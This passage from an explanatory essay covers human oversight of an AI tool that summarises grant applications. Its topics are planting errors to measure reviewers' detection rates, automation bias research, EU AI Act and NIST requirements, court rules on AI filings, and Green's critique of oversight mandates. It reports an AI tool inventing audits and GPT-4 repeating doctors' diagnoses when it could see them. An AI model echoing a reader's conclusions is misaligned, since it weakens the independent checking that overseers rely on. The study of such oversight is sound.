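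A second AI could do the source-based review more cheaply. It should get the application without the memo, since GPT-4 tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses when it could see them. The second AI might still make the same mistakes as the first tool, especially if both use the same model.

An office can measure how well its reviewers work by planting errors. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Suppose the foundation plants 20 false statements in memos, and its reviewer finds 14 of them along with seven real errors:

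detection rate = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

estimated real errors = 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

About three real errors probably got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the number missed could be between one and eight. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the foundation plants misspelled names but the tool invents audits, the test will greatly overstate the share of real errors caught.

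Planting errors in AI memos may also keep reviewers alert. In laboratory searches for objects in cluttered images, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of text, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI tools improve and errors become rarer. Planted errors could counter this by making errors more common. Researchers have planted errors in AI memos to study readers, but have not tested the practice as a regular safeguard.

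Planted errors are risky because a false statement can influence people even after a correction. The foundation should put these errors only in copies for reviewers who won't make the decision, and keep a list so that it can remove every one.

Planted errors would also improve the feedback that reviewers get. A monthly report that the tool was right 98% of the time could make the officer more likely to follow its rare mistakes, as feedback on a reliable assistant did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Telling a reviewer that he missed six of 20 planted errors, and showing him which ones, would teach him how well he checks without giving him another reason to trust the tool.

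### What the law and professional rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

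These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A private foundation's tool for summarising charities' applications probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

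Awareness is a modest requirement. In Skitka's flight simulator, a lesson about automation errors reduced one kind of mistake by about a third but did not reduce the other. Article 14 sets no detection rate that overseers must reach, and it generally leaves open whether they form a view before or after seeing the output. Its strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is close to independent review if "separately" means that the second person doesn't start from the first one's conclusion.

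NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of people working with AI, and suggests about 200 actions. One is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during later monitoring. Another is to track the outcomes of arrangements between people and AI, and improve those arrangements. An office that planted errors would be following the spirit of that advice, but the profile doesn't require it to.

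Courts rely mainly on holding one person accountable. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers under this rule. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that lawyers must verify AI output, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

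In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. This rule was better than a general duty to be careful because it specified a source independent of the AI. The federal appeals court for the region considered its own certification requirement but decided against it in 2024.

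Penalties give lawyers a reason to check, which the grants officer lacks because her mistakes mostly harm the applicant. But someone can sign a certificate without checking anything. The fall in new court cases during 2026 doesn't show that such rules work either, because AI tools were improving at the same time.

### The objection to mandatory human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, since they follow bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably tell the two apart. He also argues that a human overseer makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had trouble defending and blame the frontline worker who failed to catch its mistakes.

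The foundation's files record two approvals of the rejection, although neither person had looked for the audit. A trustee who asked about the risk of AI errors would be told, truthfully, that staff review every decision. That answer might persuade the trustee to let the tool handle larger grants.

Much of the experimental evidence supports Green's first objection. Even with cognitive forcing, Buçinca's participants caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people who never saw its suggestions. Reviews can still help, depending on their design. Reviewers can do better when they have the source passage beside each claim, or an independent set of answers to compare the memo with, than when they can only approve or reject it. Before relying on a particular design, an office can test it by planting errors.

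Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation instead of the reviewer. If its reviewers caught only six of 20 planted errors, the foundation would have to stop calling the second signature a safeguard. It could then redesign and retest the review, or stop using the summaries to reject applicants.
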